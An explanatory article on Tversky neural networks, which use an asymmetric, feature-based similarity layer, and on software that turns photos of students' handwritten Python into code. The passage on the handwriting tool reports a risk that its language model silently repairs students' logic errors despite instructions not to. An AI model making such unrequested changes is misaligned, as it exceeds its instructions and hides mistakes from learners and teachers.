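In his recent research, Doumbouya tries to make neural networks judge similarity more like people do. He published the main paper with Jurafsky and Manning in June 2025, and ICLR accepted it for 2026. His work on teaching is more practical, and its main result so far is software that reads students' handwritten programs. On his website, Doumbouya describes both as parts of one interest in how machine learning can help people learn and how psychology can guide the design of interpretable machine learning.

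### Tversky's measure of similarity

A neural network represents a word or an image as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space. It compares vectors geometrically, for example by the distance between them or their dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. These measures are symmetric, so a is always as similar to b as b is to a.

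People's judgements of similarity often aren't symmetric. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, a short web introduction to the work, Doumbouya (2025) points out that "the son is like the father" differs from "the father is like the son". He concludes that symmetric measures are incompatible with human cognition. He may be right about the measures, but a network that uses them can still behave asymmetrically. The attention mechanism in LLMs, for instance, transforms two words in different ways before taking their dot product, so swapping them can change the score.

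In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed comparing things by their features instead:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here a is being compared with b, and A and B are their sets of features. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights.

Let a be Canada and b the United States, the example on the researchers' conference poster. Suppose the shared features are worth 3, Canada's own features 1 and those of the more prominent United States 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

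S(a,b) = 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.4

S(b,a) = 3 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.4

Canada is more similar to the United States than the United States is to Canada, because the distinctive features of whichever is named first get more weight. If α and β were both 0.5, the score would be 0.5 in either direction.

### How a network can learn with sets

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in a network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It doesn't work well with sets, because an object either has a feature or lacks it, and a slight change to a number usually doesn't affect which features the object has.

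In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026) solve this by treating each object as both a vector and a set. The network learns a bank of feature vectors. An object has a feature if the dot product of the object's vector and the feature's vector is above zero, and the size of that dot product is the feature's strength. The function f adds up the strengths. For a shared feature, the network combines the two objects' strengths, for example by multiplying them or taking the smaller one. For the differences, one version counts only features that the other object lacks, while another also counts any surplus strength in a shared feature. Strengths change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust the features, the objects' vectors and the three weights.

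The practical result is the Tversky projection layer, which replaces the linear layer, one of the most common parts of a neural network. A linear layer takes the dot product of its input with each of several learned vectors. Doumbouya and his co-authors interpret those vectors as prototypes. In this view, the final layer of a digit recogniser scores an image by comparing it with a typical 0, a typical 1 and so on. A Tversky layer also compares its input with learned prototypes, but uses Tversky's formula instead of the dot product.

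One such layer can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but a linear layer can't. The linear layer's scores for (0,0) and (1,1) always have the same sum as its scores for (0,1) and (1,0), so the first two can't both be below a cut-off while the other two are above it.

A Tversky layer can do it with, for example, the features (3,−2) and (−2,3), the prototype (1,1) for the answer 0 and the prototype (3,3) for the answer 1. The input (1,0) has only the first feature, with strength 3, whereas (1,1) has both, with strength 1 each. With all three weights set to 1, the smaller strength counting as shared and any surplus as a difference, the scores are:

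| Input | Similarity to the "0" prototype | Similarity to the "1" prototype | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

This advantage is limited, because two ordinary layers with a simple cut-off between them can also compute XOR, and the Tversky layer has the cut-off built in. Training can also fail to find a solution. When the researchers trained 12,960 small networks on XOR with different settings, only about 30% reached perfect accuracy. The success rate was 53% with the best way of combining strengths and 2% with the one in the table.

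### Results on language and images

For language, the team used the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of roughly a million words of English. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words.

For images they used ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, and replaced its last layer. The main test was NABirds, a set of bird photographs in which many species look alike. The poster gives the headline results, and Papernotes' *Tversky Neural Networks*, a summary of the conference version, lists the others:

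| Test | Ordinary | Tversky |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, perplexity (lower is better)** | | |
| From scratch, shared word vectors | 112.81 | 103.99 |
| From scratch, separate word vectors | 111.79 | 98.22 |
| Pretrained, separate word vectors | 30.52 | 28.33 |
| Pretrained, shared word vectors | 18.31 | 18.62 |
| **ResNet-50 on NABirds, accuracy (higher is better)** | | |
| From scratch | 62.84% | 65.20% |
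| Pretrained, then retrained | 82.37% | 82.96% |
| Pretrained, only the last layer trained | 40.25% | 38.73% |

"Shared" means that the model uses the same vectors to read words and as prototypes for predicting them. In the first row, perplexity fell by 7.8%, and the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) fell by 34.8%, from 124 million to 81 million. When the team first ran this comparison in 2025, perplexity fell by 7.5%.

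Each of GPT-2's 12 blocks contains a stack of two large linear layers, and together these stacks have 56.7 million parameters. The parameter totals match exactly if the saving comes from replacing each stack with a single Tversky layer. The 12 new layers need 7.1 million parameters for their prototypes, and all the Tversky layers share a bank of 8,192 features, which needs another 6.3 million.

A model with 124 million parameters can easily memorise a text as short as the Penn Treebank, so cutting parameters might help regardless of the type of layer used. A fair comparison would use an ordinary GPT-2 cut down to 81 million parameters, but there doesn't seem to be one. The 2025 comparison also favoured the new layers because the team tried well over a hundred Tversky settings against one baseline and reported the best, without repeated runs to show how much luck was involved. Some settings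 did very badly, including one with a perplexity of 2,162.

The gain also disappeared in the setting that produced the best model, which used OpenAI's pretrained weights and shared word vectors. Ordinary GPT-2 was slightly better there. This test isn't completely fair either, because all the ordinary model's weights were pretrained, while the Tversky features started from random values.

The bird results are more reliable, because the gain when training from scratch, 2.36 percentage points, is much larger than the reported margins of 0.45 and 0.26. But the Tversky version had more parameters, which may explain part of the gain. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, both networks got about 99.5% right.

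In 2025, the abstract of *Tversky Neural Networks* featured a 24.7% relative improvement on NABirds when only the last layer was trained. In the conference version, according to Papernotes' figures, the Tversky layer did worse in that test, and the abstract now features the gain from training from scratch instead. The correction is to the researchers' credit, but it makes the layer less attractive to developers, who often train a small new layer on top of an existing model.

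### Are these networks easier to interpret?

Doumbouya has worked on interpreting neural networks since his time at Apple, and interpretability is the more distinctive claim here. The best evidence comes from handwritten digits. The team stored the prototypes as images and passed them through the network's earlier layers, so that people could see what the last layer had learned. The Tversky prototypes contain recognisable pen strokes, while those from the ordinary network look like noisy texture. The Tversky prototype for 7 has both a serif at the upper left and a bar across the middle, as if it combined different people's ways of writing the digit.

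The two networks also differed in depth, though. The ordinary network had three linear layers in a row where the other had a single Tversky layer. The ordinary network's prototype images therefore had to pass through two more layers, which alone could make them harder to recognise. The Tversky network was also slightly less accurate, at 98.7% against 99.1%.

Sets can also be used to find the features that one word has and another lacks. On the poster, "love" minus "like" gives words such as "romance", "marriage" and "devotion", while "like" minus "love" gives "akin", "resembling" and "analogous". This neatly separates two senses of "like". The list of features the two words share is messier, with "adore" next to fragments such as "neighb" and "comr".

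These examples show that some individual comparisons make sense to people. Explaining why a language model gave a particular answer is much harder, because it involves many layers and thousands of unnamed features. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that developers could one day correct a network by editing its prototypes. For instance, if a network had never seen a 7 with a bar, developers could add the bar to its prototype.

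The claim that the networks are "psychologically plausible" also needs more support. In trained networks, α tended to be larger than β, as Tversky's theory predicts. But a classifier only compares images with prototypes, so its accuracy doesn't depend on getting the reverse comparison right. A direct test would compare the network's similarity scores with people's ratings of the same pairs, which Papernotes lists as future work.

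### Would it work in larger models?

GPT-2 and ResNet-50 are small and old by current standards, and there appear to be no published results for a large modern model. The closest thing to an independent test comes from a hobbyist, Blackroot, whose *Tversky All Test 100MIsh* describes a language model with 90.8 million parameters and a more modern design than GPT-2. Its final training error was about 2, compared with about 2.2 for an equivalent model with linear layers. Blackroot expected Tversky layers to become a mainstay of some kinds of network.

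This is one informal comparison, and the model is smaller than GPT-2, so the problems it uncovered are more useful than the result. The strict cut-off at zero made training unstable, so Blackroot replaced it with a smooth curve. Poor starting values for the shared features could ruin the whole network. In the version that did best on XOR, the output layer would have needed about 16.5 terabytes of memory to hold a value for every combination of 50,257 possible tokens, 4,096 features and about 10,000 positions in the text. Blackroot used a version that needed less memory, but still had to process the text in batches a quarter of the usual size.

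Better programming could solve some of this. Verskyt, a Python library, provides Tversky layers and tools for examining their prototypes. Doumbouya lists a talk at NVIDIA Research in October 2025 and a provisional US patent filing on "set-based similarity architectures", so he seems to see practical uses. For now, the layer looks promising in small networks trained from scratch, but there is little evidence about how it performs in large ones.

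### Reading handwritten programs

Students can learn to program with pen and paper, which is cheap and less intimidating for those who have never used a computer, but they can't run what they write. A teacher with one phone could solve this for a whole class if software could turn a photo of the page into working code. The problem is familiar to teachers at GNCode, the teaching project in Guinea that Doumbouya co-founded and listed as one of his affiliations on the paper.

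Islam, Doumbouya and colleagues (2024), in *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, built such software for Python. Md Sazzad Islam, also at Stanford, and Doumbouya contributed equally, and Manning and Piech were the other authors. The main system has three steps:

1. Microsoft's text-recognition service, the most accurate of four they tried, reads each line and records its position.
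2. A second program works out the indentation, which Python uses to show which lines belong together.
3. A language model corrects reading errors, such as missing underscores.

Indentation is difficult to detect because people don't start handwritten lines at exactly the same point. One of the team's two methods measures how far each line starts to the right of the one before. In a photo 1,000 pixels wide, a real indent averaged 78 pixels and an accidental shift 7. The program calculates whether an indent or an accident is more likely, and the two are equally likely at about 27 pixels. When a line starts further left than the one before, the program gives it the indentation level of the earlier line it aligns with best.

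Unlike ordinary text recognition, the language model in the third step can program, so it may fix the student's mistakes along with the reading errors, and the student would then never discover them. The team therefore gave the model strict instructions not to fix any logic, and tested whether it followed them with 11 programs that contained typical beginners' mistakes. Another 44 photos showed correct programs by students of Code in Place.

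The team measured error by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the output into what the student meant, then dividing by the program's length. The error rate fell from 30% with the best existing method to 5%, with few unwanted repairs. The team also tried a single model that reads the photo directly, and released both sets of programs for other researchers.

An error rate of 5% means about ten wrong characters in a 200-character program, and one can be enough to stop it from running. Eleven programs are also too few to show how often unwanted repairs would happen in a real class, especially as the researchers wrote most of them. Code in Place is an online course, so its students already had access to computers, and the team didn't test the system with the students who would need it most. Newer models probably read handwriting better, but they are also better at programming,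 so they may be more likely to repair a student's work.

### NeuralPAC

Doumbouya lists another teaching project, a 2024 manuscript called *NeuralPAC: Teaching with Analogies and Contrasts in Neural Feature Spaces*, which he doesn't appear to have published. The title suggests a method that uses a network's internal representations to choose examples that are alike in some ways and different in others. Tversky's formula also separates shared from distinctive features, so the teaching research may have led him to it, though he hasn't said so publicly.
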